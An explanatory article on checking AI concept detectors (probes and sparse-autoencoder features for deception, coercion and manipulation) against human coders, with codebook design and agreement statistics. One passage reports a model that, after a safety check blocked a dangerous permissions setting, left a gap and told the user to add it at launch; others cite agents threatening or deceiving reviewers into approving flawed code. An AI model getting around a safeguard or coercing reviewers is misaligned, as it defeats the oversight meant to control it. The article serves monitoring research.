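# Validating Concept Detectors in AI Models Against Human Coders

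## What are concept detectors, and why compare them with human coders?

A concept detector is a tool that checks the internal activity of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, for a named concept such as deception, manipulation or coercion. Developers build these tools partly because a model's written output may leave out something important, and partly because nobody can read millions of conversations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that Google DeepMind already uses detectors to screen requests to its Gemini models for cyberattacks. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document released with that model, Anthropic describes using detectors to pick out suspicious transcripts during training.

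Naming a detector "deception" implies that it detects what people ordinarily mean by that word, and this claim needs to be checked. Social scientists have long checked such labels by writing down rules, giving them to several people, and seeing whether those people label the same material alike. Validating a concept detector against human coders means comparing its output with labels that people produced by following such rules.

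### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, called activations. Patterns across many activations have obvious meanings, though no single activation does. *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on running detectors inside live systems, cites research showing that activations carry information that the output text does not, including whether the model treats a statement as true.

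A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from activations. To build one, researchers start with labelled texts, such as 200 assistant replies, half deceptive and half honest. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports that probes usually need tens to hundreds of examples. It adds that researchers usually prompt another language model to write these examples, because real cases of the concepts people most want to monitor are scarce.

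The researcher then runs every text through the model and records the activations at some layer, often one near the middle. Next comes the fitting. The language model stays frozen throughout, as *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, specifies; only the probe's own numbers change. For a linear probe, the simplest kind, the score is

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

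where the h's are the d activations, the w's are weights that the probe learns, and b is a constant. The weights together pick out a direction: the further a text's activations lie along it, the higher the score. To compare scores with probabilities, researchers commonly pass them through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses this form as its baseline for detecting deception.

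Fitting means choosing the weights that produce the fewest and smallest mistakes on the labelled texts. *Telling FIBS* gives each text a penalty of ln(1 + e^(−ys)), where s is the text's score and y is +1 for a text with the trait and −1 for a text without it. The penalty for a deceptive text is about 0.05 if it scores 3 and about 3.05 if it scores −3. The computer adjusts the weights until the average penalty stops falling.

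Take an invented model with only three activations per text. Suppose the fitted weights are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, with b = −0.5, and a new reply produces activations of 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5. The score is

(0.8 × 2.0) + (0.3 × −1.0) + (−0.4 × 0.5) − 0.5 = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6

and the logistic function turns 0.6 into about 0.65. Whether that counts as deception depends on the threshold, the value above which the detector raises a flag. At a threshold of 0.5 the reply gets a flag, and at 0.9 it does not.

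The choice of threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, which mathematics alone can't settle. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted average of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. A monitor is a detector with a threshold and some consequence when a score crosses it.

Real transcripts have many tokens, each with its own activations, so the probe also needs a way to combine many scores into one. Averaging can hide a short, blatant passage. If 10 tokens in a transcript of 1,000 score 5 and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.94. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that look for peaks instead, though a long innocent transcript offers more chances for a stray token to score high. The choice matters when comparing a probe with human coders. If a coder labels a whole conversation "coercive"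 because of one sentence, an averaging probe will disagree with that coder simply because it combines scores differently.

Probes are popular because they add little to the cost of running a model. They use activations the model computes anyway, as *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes in tracing how probes moved from analysis to production. Having a second language model read every conversation can double the cost.

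### Features and their names

The other common kind of detector starts without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list, nearly all zeros, and then rebuilds the original from it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, write the two steps as

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)  and  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the original list of activations, f is the long list, x̂ is the reconstruction, and the W's and b's are numbers that the network learns. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises non-zero entries, so typically fewer than 1% of entries are active for any given input. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the activations, called a feature. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to specialise.

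Training does not name the features, so a person has to look at the texts that activate a feature and work out what they have in common. Kim and colleagues give two easy examples. A feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" seems to detect mathematics, and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" seems to detect typing errors. Since a typical autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, researchers hand most of this work to a language model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one such procedure. The language model receives ten documents that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked, and ten that do not, and writes a description of when the feature activates.

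A name chosen this way is a hypothesis about a sample of texts. Kim and colleagues discuss one way it can fail, called feature absorption, in which a feature appears to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions where some other feature activates instead. A "deception" feature like this would fail to activate on some deceptive texts, and nobody could tell which ones from the name.

Whoever labels the training data for a probe decides what counts as deception before training, while whoever names a feature decides afterwards, by reading the examples and picking a word. In current practice, a language model often makes both decisions.

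### What content analysts do

Social scientists use content analysis to turn text into data. *Content Analysis* (1989), from GAO, the audit office of the United States Congress, defines it as a set of procedures for putting unstructured information into a form that can be analysed. In GAO's *Content Analysis* (1996), evaluators select the material, plan the analysis and code the text, then analyse the data only after establishing that they are reliable.

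*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) works through a small example about how local newspapers covered a challenger running against an incumbent. Five trained coders, working alone, rate the tone of 40 articles drawn at random from the week before the election. They use a four-point scale, from the challenger as a sure loser (0) to the challenger as a likely winner (3). Not every coder rates every article, so there are 159 ratings out of a possible 200. The researchers then calculate a reliability statistic from the ratings. The best-known ones, kappa and alpha, measure how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If the coders disagree too much, the researchers should not use the ratings to draw conclusions about the newspapers.

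Coders label examples using a codebook, which contains the rules, definitions, examples and borderline cases, and they must rely on nothing else. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, says that coders may not talk to one another about the task. A researcher who recruits close acquaintances, gives undocumented training or lets coders settle doubtful cases by consensus will get agreement that looks better than it is. If two coders agree because they discussed the task, their agreement shows that they share an understanding, but not that the written rules would lead the next coder, who wasn't part of that discussion, to the same label.

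Krippendorff separates three things a researcher might test. Stability is whether one coder repeats their own labels on a second pass. Replicability is whether different coders, working apart, produce the same labels. Accuracy is whether the labels match a trusted standard. Accuracy would be the strongest evidence, but trusted standards rarely exist, and where one does exist there is little reason to pay coders. Content analysts therefore mostly settle for replicability. Scoring a detector against human labels is an accuracy test that treats those labels as the trusted standard, even though content analysts seldom claim that such labels are accurate.

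### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether independent coders give the same labels to the same material, and validity is whether those labels capture the intended concept. *Reliability and Validity*, a short textbook chapter, treats the two as separate requirements, and it is easy to satisfy one without the other.

Suppose a codebook defines a reply as "deceptive" whenever it contains a false statement, and coders have a reference book to check against. They will agree nearly every time, but they will also mark a reply as deceptive when a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia by mistake. Their labels are reliable, but they measure error rather than deception.

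If the codebook says only "mark the reply deceptive if it seems deceptive to you", it names the right concept, but two coders with different instincts will produce different data, and there is no way to tell which data set is about deception. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, therefore treat reliability as a prerequisite for demonstrating validity. Reliability alone is not enough, however. A probe with fixed weights always returns the same score for the same activations, but that consistency is no evidence that the score tracks deception.

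### Counting hits and errors

Once there are labels to compare with, a handful of counts describe how a detector did. Suppose coders label 200 transcripts, and the detector flags some of them:

| | Deception present | Deception absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Detector does not flag | 10 | 152 | 162 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Prevalence is the share of cases in which the behaviour is present, here 40 of 200, or 20%. Recall is the share of cases with the behaviour that the detector flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of cases without the behaviour that it flags, here 8 of 160, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the behaviour, here 30 of 38, or about 79%. People often confuse precision with recall, but recall matters to someone worried about missed cases, while precision matters to the person who has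 to investigate the flagged ones.

Moving the threshold changes all of these except prevalence. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. If two real cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and three innocent ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the real case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

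A detector with a good AUROC can still be a poor monitor. In the same five cases, the threshold must be at least 0.6 to avoid flagging any innocent case, and the detector then catches only one of the two real cases. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, therefore reports recall at fixed false-positive rates alongside AUROC.

All of these figures use the coders' verdict as the reference label, the one treated as correct. The heading "Deception present" means that the coders judged deception to be present. If 4 of the 8 false alarms were real deceptions that the coders overlooked, the same detector's precision would rise from 79% to 89% (34 of 38), and its false-positive rate would fall by about half, to 2.6% (4 of 156).

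### When the coder and the detector disagree

Concept detectors measure a model's internal states, which human coders can't see when they label its text. This difference can make it hard to check detectors against coders, as a case from Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview shows. A safety check had blocked the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was right, then left a gap in the script for the setting and wrote a comment telling the user to add it at launch. While it wrote this, features named for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, although the text Anthropic examined didn't mention any of them.

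A coder might read the comment and mark "no concealment". The coder may be wrong, since getting around a block is evasion even when it is openly documented, and a better codebook would have caught the error. Or the features may be wrong, since Anthropic's monitoring found some that activated only because the model was reading about a concept or writing fiction that involved it. Or both may be right, because the coder is judging what the text says while the features reflect what the model was representing as it wrote. Anthropic leans towards this last explanation. It holds that the features tracked the model's circumvention of a check, without implying that the model regarded this as wrong.

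These explanations call for different repairs, a clearer rule if the coder was wrong and a better detector if the detector was. If the two are measuring different things, neither needs fixing, and retraining the detector to match the coder would remove the information it adds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated investigator that looks for places where the model's internal representations differ from what it wrote, a task for which a detector that always agreed with a careful reader would be useless.

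Human coders are fallible, but without their labels, detectors could end up being checked only against other models' output. Kim and colleagues describe a self-referential loop in which language models both write the explanations of features and grade them, with no external reference for either task. Probes trained and tested on model-written examples are in much the same position. Human coders provide an external reference, and a detector named "deception" is named with their word.

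How much a coder can tell from the text alone depends on the concept. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that distinguishing strategic deception from simpler behaviour requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, which a coder may not be able to establish from a transcript. Coercion is easier to judge. A threat has to reach its target to work, so most of the evidence is in the text.

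## How is a concept such as coercion turned into a coding rule?

Two people can read the same text and disagree about whether it shows coercion. Suppose one AI agent tells another, "If you reject this, the release slips to March." One coder might read this as a threat and another as a statement about the schedule. Before labelling starts, a codebook has to settle cases like this by replacing the everyday word with a narrower definition that strangers can apply.

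### Defining the concept

Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, describe three ways to define a concept such as "protest". A researcher can use the word alone, copy a dictionary entry, or stipulate a meaning for the study. In one conflict dataset, a protest needs at least three people, in public and in person, who are not themselves violent. A project that counts crowds in the United States sets no minimum size and includes violent protesters. The right label for a newspaper report of angry young people smashing shop windows therefore depends on the codebook. Neither definition is more accurate, since each serves a different study.

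Halterman and Keith also separate mistakes in a definition from mistakes in applying it. Better coders reduce only the second kind. If a codebook for coercion doesn't exclude fiction, a coder who follows it perfectly will label fictional villains' behavior as coercion, and a detector that always agrees with that coder will flag novelists for writing about it.

Human coders given only the word "protest" ask whether strikes count or how many people have to take part, and the researcher has to decide. A language model given the same word returns plausible labels even if the researcher has not settled these questions.

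### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, studied AI agents trying to sway other AI agents, for example by getting a reviewer to approve flawed code. They distinguish three kinds of influence by how each one works on the target:

- **Persuasion** supplies information, arguments or framings, and the target comes to prefer the requested action. ("This flaw is very hard to exploit, and here is why.")
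- **Deception** feeds the target false premises. ("The security team has already signed this off", when it hasn't.)
- **Coercion** threatens or imposes costs, and the target complies to avoid them. ("Approve it, or I'll get you taken off this project.")

Coercion and deception often occur together. An agent that threatens to use a power it doesn't have, for example, is doing both. Some codebooks handle overlap with a precedence rule. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026), a study of coding political events, uses one in which "material conflict" outranks "verbal conflict" whenever both seem to fit. This suits a database that needs one label per event. For checking detectors, it is better to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each concept, because a deception probe is correct to flag a deceptive threat even though the threat is also coercive.

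Manipulation is the hardest of the four terms to classify. Smith and colleagues treat it as one of eight persuasion techniques, the one that exploits mental biases such as reluctance to abandon a sunk cost. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversations between AI assistants and simulated users, uses it as an umbrella term for strategic, covert influence that interferes with or bypasses a person's rational deliberation. Its 15 strategies include fabrication, which would count as deception under the three-way scheme, and emotional blackmail, which can amount to coercion. A "manipulation" probe trained on one study's labels and tested on the other's would score poorly even if it had learned its training labels perfectly.

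Studies also differ in how far they extend deception beyond false statements. In *DECOR*, Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026) had annotators look for three forms of deception: falsification (inventing facts or misattributing data), concealment (leaving out material risks) and equivocation (using vague framing to mask a problem). Smith and colleagues count only claims that the scenario's documents contradict, and exclude omission and selective emphasis.

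This difference can change the label in one *DECOR* scenario, where a model has to promote a private college that has no elite partnerships. The model doesn't mention this and writes that the college is "actively expanding" in that direction. This is clearly concealment, but under the narrower rule it counts only if a coder can find a document that contradicts the claim of expansion.

The broad definition is closer to how people mislead each other in ordinary life, but it is harder to apply. Cai and colleagues found that annotators struggled to tell equivocation from a teacher's simplification. The narrow definition gives coders something they can look up but misses a good deal of deception. Neither definition establishes whether the model knew that what it wrote was false.

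### Writing the entry

Before writing rules, the researcher has to choose the coding unit, the piece of material that receives one label. Smith and colleagues had annotators answer yes-or-no questions about a whole conversation and then judge individual passages quoted from it. A label for the whole conversation is quick to produce but doesn't show where the threat is. A single sentence may be too short, since a demand and the threat behind it can be in neighbouring sentences. One message is a reasonable compromise for coercion.

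The researcher also has to decide how much surrounding text the coder may read. Earlier messages are fair to include, because a remark about someone's job can be harmless or threatening depending on what came before. Later messages should be left out, because they would give the coder evidence that was not available to the detector. A model's activations at any point reflect only the text up to that point.

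*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) recommends a fixed format for each codebook entry: a label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what does and does not fit, and examples of both. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), a paper on coding tutoring sessions, adds fields for cases that barely qualify and cases that just miss. Here is an invented entry for coercion along those lines.

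| Part | Text of the entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Coercion |
| Unit | One message from the AI, read with everything before it and nothing after it |
| Definition | The AI tries to make someone do something by stating or implying that it will otherwise harm them or a third party |
| Counts | Threats to someone's record, access, money, reputation or safety; hints, if the coder can point to both the demand and the harm; offers to undo harm the AI has already caused, in return for compliance |
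| Does not count | Consequences the AI does not control; urgency, flattery or forceful argument; threats inside fiction; quoting, describing or warning about threats |
| Barely counts | "I write your performance review, so think carefully before you reject this." |
| Just misses | "I'll have to raise this with your manager", with no harm named |

Much of this adapts the instructions that Smith and colleagues gave their annotators. The last row deals with an inconsistency in those instructions. They count a threat to escalate to leadership as a threat in the question about the whole conversation, but the rules for individual passages exclude talk of escalation that names no harm. A coder following both could find a threat in a conversation but no threatening passage in it. Either rule is defensible, but the same rule has to apply at both levels.

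The entry covers only what the AI writes. An agent can also punish someone silently, by using a tool that damages their standing. Smith and colleagues identified such acts from the log of tool calls. Without a similar rule, a detector's response to a silent punishment would count as a false alarm.

### Applying it to four transcripts

A coder with this entry should label one of the following four invented transcripts.

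| Transcript | Coercion? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer rejects an agent's insecure code. The agent writes, "Pass it by noon, or I'll file the complaint that ends your contract." | Yes | There is a demand and a harm, and the agent would cause the harm |
| A user asks whether to bother with an overdue tax return. The AI replies, "If you don't file it, the tax office will fine you." | No | The tax office controls the fine |
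| A user asks for a scene from a thriller. The AI writes a kidnapper who tells a mayor, "Sign, or you'll never see your daughter again." | No | The threat is part of a story and makes no demand on anyone outside it |
| A law student asks how blackmail works. The AI explains that a blackmailer demands money for keeping a secret, and gives an example. | No | The AI describes a threat without making one |

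All four contain the language of threats, so a detector that responds to that language would flag them all, with 100% recall and 25% precision.

The tax warning has the same form as a threat, "do this, or something bad will happen." It differs from the complaint against the reviewer only in who would cause the harm. If the AI had made up the fine to scare the user into acting, the coder should still leave "coercion" blank and mark "deception". Yue and colleagues would probably call this false urgency, one of their 15 kinds of manipulation.

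The codebook entry for coercion would be better if it included a test for whether anyone outside the story is under pressure to comply, rather than excluding all fiction. For example, an AI's character in a role-playing game might tell the user to keep playing or lose their saved files. If the AI really can delete the files, the threat reaches a real person, so the coder should label it.

The blackmail lesson is the easiest of the four for a person to code, but possibly the hardest for a detector, because nearly every sentence in it is about coercion. Cai and colleagues make the same exception in their rule on truthfulness. Text does not violate the rule if it merely mentions, quotes, criticises or warns about a falsehood.

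### Piloting, training and freezing

A pilot helps researchers find problems in the rules before coders label the full dataset. Several coders separately label a small batch and report the cases they found difficult. For coercion, one of these would probably be a landlord's request that the AI draft a letter threatening a tenant with eviction. This doesn't meet the definition of coercion because the landlord, not the AI, would carry out the eviction. A coder who considers the letter's effect on the tenant may well call it coercion anyway. The researcher might add a separate label for threats drafted on someone else's behalf to preserve both views.

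Codebook revisions should address only problems that coders actually had. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* uses a language model to revise codebook entries, and requires it to trace every new rule to an expert's answer and every new example to a passage that readers disputed. Examples should be checked as carefully as definitions. Smith and colleagues compared their annotators with a model judge, a language model prompted to do the same labelling. For three persuasion techniques, the examples were somewhat broader than the definitions. The judge tended to follow the examples and the annotators the definitions, so they were in effect using different codebooks.

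Turning a concept into coding rules takes time. Halterman and Keith cite a widely used codebook for political events that took three to six people about six months to develop.

Annotators then train on material that will not appear in the final test. Yue and colleagues trained 14 annotators, checked that they understood all 15 strategies, and had two people label each conversation independently. Anything a trainer explains aloud belongs in the codebook, since the next team will have only that document, and often not even that. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) set out to repeat published political science studies using language models. Most of the codebooks were unpublished, so the researchers had to reconstruct the rules from the articles, with GPT-5.5 as a drafting aid.

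Once training and revision are finished, the researcher freezes the codebook, which means giving it a version number and no longer editing it. The coders then label new transcripts, working alone. The researcher calculates reliability from these labels only, because coders who discussed a transcript in the pilot may remember what the group decided. With 300 transcripts, a team might use 40 for the pilot and 60 for revision and training, and leave 200 unopened for the test. If the coders disagree too much in the test, the researcher can revise the rules again, but the next test needs another unopened batch.

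Coders can still discuss their labels after the reliability test. The two annotators for *DECOR* labelled everything separately, then settled their disagreements together. Their separate labels show how reliable the coding was, and detectors are scored against the labels they agreed on.

### Matching the coder's unit to the detector's

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists the common ways to combine a probe's token scores into a single score that can be compared with a coder's label. The simplest are to take the mean, the highest score, or the score of the last token. A "maximum of rolling means" averages the scores within a short sliding window and keeps the highest average. A softmax-weighted average gives each token a weight proportional to e^(s/φ), where s is its score and φ is a constant, so high-scoring tokens count the most. An attention probe learns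 the weights from training data instead.

This example uses two invented messages of ten tokens each. The first contains a real threat three tokens long, and its probe scores are −2, −1, −2, 4, 5, 3, −1, −2, −2, −2. The second is innocent, but the probe gives one word a high score, and its scores are −2, −1, −2, −2, 5, −2, −1, −2, −2, −2. With a window of three tokens and φ = 1, the options give these results.

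| Way of combining | Real threat | Innocent message |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Last token | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Maximum | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Softmax-weighted average | 4.5 | 4.9 |

At a threshold of 2, the mean and the last token miss the threat. The maximum and the softmax average catch it but also flag the innocent message, which the softmax average ranks above the threat. Only the rolling window classifies both messages correctly. This result depends on the threat being about as long as the window, so it doesn't justify using rolling windows everywhere. Kramár and colleagues use windows of ten tokens by default.

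A scoring method that works better on short examples can fail on the long transcripts that coders read. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for four concepts, including ambition and envy, on examples of one to three sentences. On a separate set of short texts, averaging across all tokens beat using the last token at most layers of the model. They then ran the probes word by word through stories of 32 sentences, only two of which expressed the concept. The score based on the latest token rose during those two sentences and fell again afterwards. The running average did not show this pattern because too many unrelated words diluted it.

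If coders label each message, the researcher should combine token scores within each message and compare message by message. If they label a whole transcript "coercive" because any one message in it is, the researcher should use the highest message score. Cai and colleagues do this for conversations, although their tool reads text rather than activations. Scoring larger units can hide errors. If the threat is in message 12 of 20 and the detector flags only message 7, scoring by transcript counts the detector as correct even though it missed the threat and raised a false alarm.

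The detector should also score the same speaker the coder does. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) combines scores only over a chosen set of tokens, which it calls the detection mask. The codebook entry above covers only the AI's messages, so the mask should leave out the user's. Otherwise a user who threatens the AI will make the AI look coercive. The mask won't fully solve this, because activations in the AI's reply can still reflect the user's threat.

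### Defining a concept by building examples

Abdelwahab and colleagues defined each concept in order to generate training data for probes, a process they call delineation. The team drafted a definition, then had a language model write examples with and without the concept, without showing it the draft. Each researcher independently relabelled the examples using both the draft and their own intuition. They added anything their intuition relied on that was missing from the draft, and cut whatever proved irrelevant. After two or three rounds, they had a final definition. They defined envy, for instance, as resentment or discontent at another person's perceived advantage, which the envious person lacks and wants.

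The steps so far are much like piloting a codebook, but the next has no counterpart in content analysis. The researchers took sentences from old books as templates and had a language model write two new texts on each template, one with the concept and one without. For ambition, one text has Jake aiming for a million followers, and its partner has Sarah wanting her followers to see something. The researchers also used word stems such as "ambit" and "aspir" to find and remove any pair that named the concept outright. Unlike a codebook alone, training on these pairs prevents a probe from succeeding just by spotting the word "ambition" or a particular sentence structure.

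The method is weaker on borderline cases, which are what a codebook mainly exists to settle. Its prompt for negative examples asked for texts unrelated to the concept, and excluded even texts about its opposite. For coercion, the positive examples would be threats and the negative examples would be unrelated small talk, with no warnings about tax fines. The kidnapper might well count as a positive example, because the method labels texts by whether they imply the concept, not by whether the AI is coercing anyone. The word filter would probably remove the blackmail lesson. A probe could score almost perfectly on such data and still flag all four transcripts.

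The researchers used a model judge to label the full datasets, refining its prompt until it matched more than 90% of a smaller set of human labels. For ambition, they first dropped 37 of the 397 hand-labelled examples because the annotators disagreed or were unsure about them. A codebook most needs testing on such cases. The judge's reported 98% accuracy for ambition is probably slightly too high, because the researchers left these cases out and tuned the prompt against the remaining labels. For investigation and democracy, only one person did the hand-labelling, so agreement between annotators can't be measured.

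The two methods would work well together. A frozen codebook could specify the negative examples, and the template method could produce matched pairs for each one. One pair could be the kidnapper's line inside a story and the same line sent to a real mayor. Another could be a fine that the tax office imposes and one that the AI threatens to impose itself.

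## What do kappa and alpha measure?

After two coders have labeled the test batch, the researcher needs to know how well their labels match. Raw agreement, the share of transcripts to which both coders gave the same label, is close to useless for a rare concept.

Suppose two coders label 1,000 transcripts for coercion:

| | Coder B: coercive | Coder B: not coercive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: coercive | 10 | 10 | 20 |
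| Coder A: not coercive | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Coders A and B agree on 980 of the 1,000 transcripts, or 98%. Someone who read nothing and answered "not coercive" every time would also agree with coder A on 980. The figure is the same because nearly all the agreement comes from transcripts that contain nothing to mark. Coders A and B agree on only 10 of the 30 transcripts that at least one of them marked.

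*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a chapter from a statistics textbook, gives a milder case. Observer A agrees with observer B on 80% of subjects, and also agrees on 80% with observer C, who always answers "No". Observer D's answers bear no relation to A's, but the two still agree on 68% of subjects.

### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed subtracting the agreement that two coders would reach if their labels had nothing to do with each other. Coders A and B each mark 2% of the transcripts. If their choices were unrelated, both would mark 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the transcripts, and both would leave 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604 unmarked. They would agree on 96.08% of the transcripts without any shared idea of what coercion is. Writing p_a for the observed agreement and p_e for the expected agreement, kappa is

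κ = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.0192 / 0.0392 = 0.49

The coders agreed on 19.2 more transcripts than unrelated coders would have, out of a possible 39.2 more. Kappa is the ratio of these two numbers, about 0.49. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The coder who always answers "not coercive" gets exactly 0, because observed and expected agreement are both 98%.

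Now suppose half the transcripts in the batch are coercive. Both coders mark the same 490, each marks 10 more that the other doesn't, and both leave the remaining 490 unmarked. There are still 20 disagreements, so raw agreement is still 98%. But two coders who each marked half the transcripts at random would agree only 50% of the time, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.96.

Even when a category isn't rare, kappa can be higher for coders who disagree about how common it is than for coders who agree, because kappa calculates chance agreement from each coder's own marking rate. Suppose two coders agree on 60 of 100 transcripts, with both marking 30 and both leaving 30 unmarked. If each coder marks 20 of the other 40 alone, kappa is 0.20. If coder A marks all 40 and coder B marks none of them, kappa rises to 0.31, even though coder A is evidently applying a looser rule. Hayes and Krippendorff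 reject kappa as a measure of reliability partly for this reason.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha is built from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the labels were assigned to the transcripts at random. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) calculates both from the pooled labels, regardless of which coder gave each label.

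The coercion batch has 2,000 labels, of which 40 are "coercive" and 1,960 are "not coercive". The coders disagree on 20 of the 1,000 transcripts, so D_o is 0.02. To get D_e, imagine putting all 2,000 labels in a bag and drawing two. They differ if one comes from the 40 and the other from the 1,960, in either order:

D_e = (2 × 40 × 1,960) / (2,000 × 1,999) = 0.0392

We use 1,999 because the first draw leaves one fewer label in the bag. Alpha is 1 − 0.02/0.0392 = 0.49. For the half-coercive batch, it is 0.96. These values match kappa because the two coders mark equally often. When they don't, alpha and kappa differ. In the example with 100 transcripts, alpha is 0.20 whether the coders split the 40 disagreements or coder A accounts for all of them.

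In Krippendorff's smallest example, two observers, Meg and Owen, give yes-or-no answers on ten items and agree on six. Six of their 20 answers are "yes", so D_e is (2 × 6 × 14) / (20 × 19) = 0.442. The observed disagreement is 0.4, so alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442 = 0.095, which means their 60% agreement is barely better than shuffled answers would produce.

An older measure, Scott's pi (1955), pools the labels in the same way, but its chance agreement is calculated as if the first label were put back in the bag before the second draw. In a large batch, pi and alpha are nearly the same.

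### More coders, missing labels and ordered scales

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders. Fleiss's kappa can handle more than two, but it extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. Krippendorff's alpha also works with any number of coders, and they don't all have to label the same transcripts.

Alpha compares every pair of labels on a transcript. If three coders answer yes, yes and no, there are six ordered pairs, of which two match and four do not. Each pair is weighted by 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of labels on the transcript, so that each transcript's weights add up to its number of labels. In this example, the six pairs each have a weight of 1/2, for a total of three. A transcript with four labels has twelve pairs, each with a weight of 1/3, for a total of four. A transcript with only one label has no pairs, so alpha excludes it.

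In Krippendorff's example, four observers label 12 units, but 7 of the 48 possible labels are missing. One of the remaining 41 is the only label on its unit, so it can't be compared with another. Alpha is calculated from the other 40 and is 0.743. The calculation is the same whatever the reason a label is missing, so if coders skip the transcripts they find hard, alpha will be too high.

Some codebooks have coders grade a concept instead of answering yes or no. Suppose coders rate coercion as 0 for none, 1 for a veiled hint and 2 for an open threat. Confusing a hint with a threat is a smaller error than confusing a threat with nothing, so alpha weights each disagreement by a squared difference, in both D_o and D_e. If the grades are evenly spaced numbers, a disagreement between 0 and 1 counts for 1 and one between 0 and 2 counts for 4. If they are only ranks, the penalty depends on how many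 labels lie between the two grades, so a disagreement that spans heavily used grades gets a larger penalty.

The choice of scale can change alpha a great deal. Hayes and Krippendorff got an alpha of 0.48 when they treated the four tone grades in their newspaper example as unordered categories, and 0.76 when they treated them as ranks, because most disagreements were only one grade apart. The higher figure is right for that study because the grades have a natural order. But researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results, so that they don't just pick the one that gives the higher alpha.

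### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet objects that kappa and Scott's pi treat every label as a possible product of chance. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes instead that a coder either knows the answer or guesses. Two coders can then agree by chance only if at least one of them guesses. If guessing means flipping a coin, they will agree half the time in those cases.

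Nobody can see which labels were guesses, so Gwet estimates the share from how evenly the labels split. A coder who guessed every time would mark about half the transcripts. If p is the average share of transcripts that the coders mark, Gwet's estimate of the guessing rate is 4p(1 − p), which is 0 when everything gets the same label and 1 when the labels split evenly. Half of that is the chance agreement:

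p_e = 2p(1 − p)

AC1 then uses the same formula as kappa with this p_e. In the coercion batch, p is 0.02, the estimated guessing rate is about 8%, and p_e is 0.0392, so AC1 is (0.98 − 0.0392) / (1 − 0.0392) = 0.98. Gwet also gives a version for more coders and more categories.

Here are all four measures on three batches of 1,000. The last column pairs the original coder A with the person who marks nothing.

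| | 2% marked | Half marked | Coder B marks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Alpha | 0.49 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| AC1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

On a rare concept, AC1 gives someone who labels every transcript negative without reading it the same score as a coder who finds half of what coder A finds, which is a serious drawback for checking labels of rare behaviour. When the labels split evenly, AC1's estimate of how often coders guess is 100%, even for coders who agree on 98% of transcripts. In Gwet's own analysis, AC1's bias is largest at a prevalence of about 50%.

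### The argument over rare categories

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa. One is that kappa can rise when the coders' totals differ, as with coder A's looser rule. The other, which has caused far more argument, is that kappa can be low when raw agreement is high, as in the batch with 2% marked.

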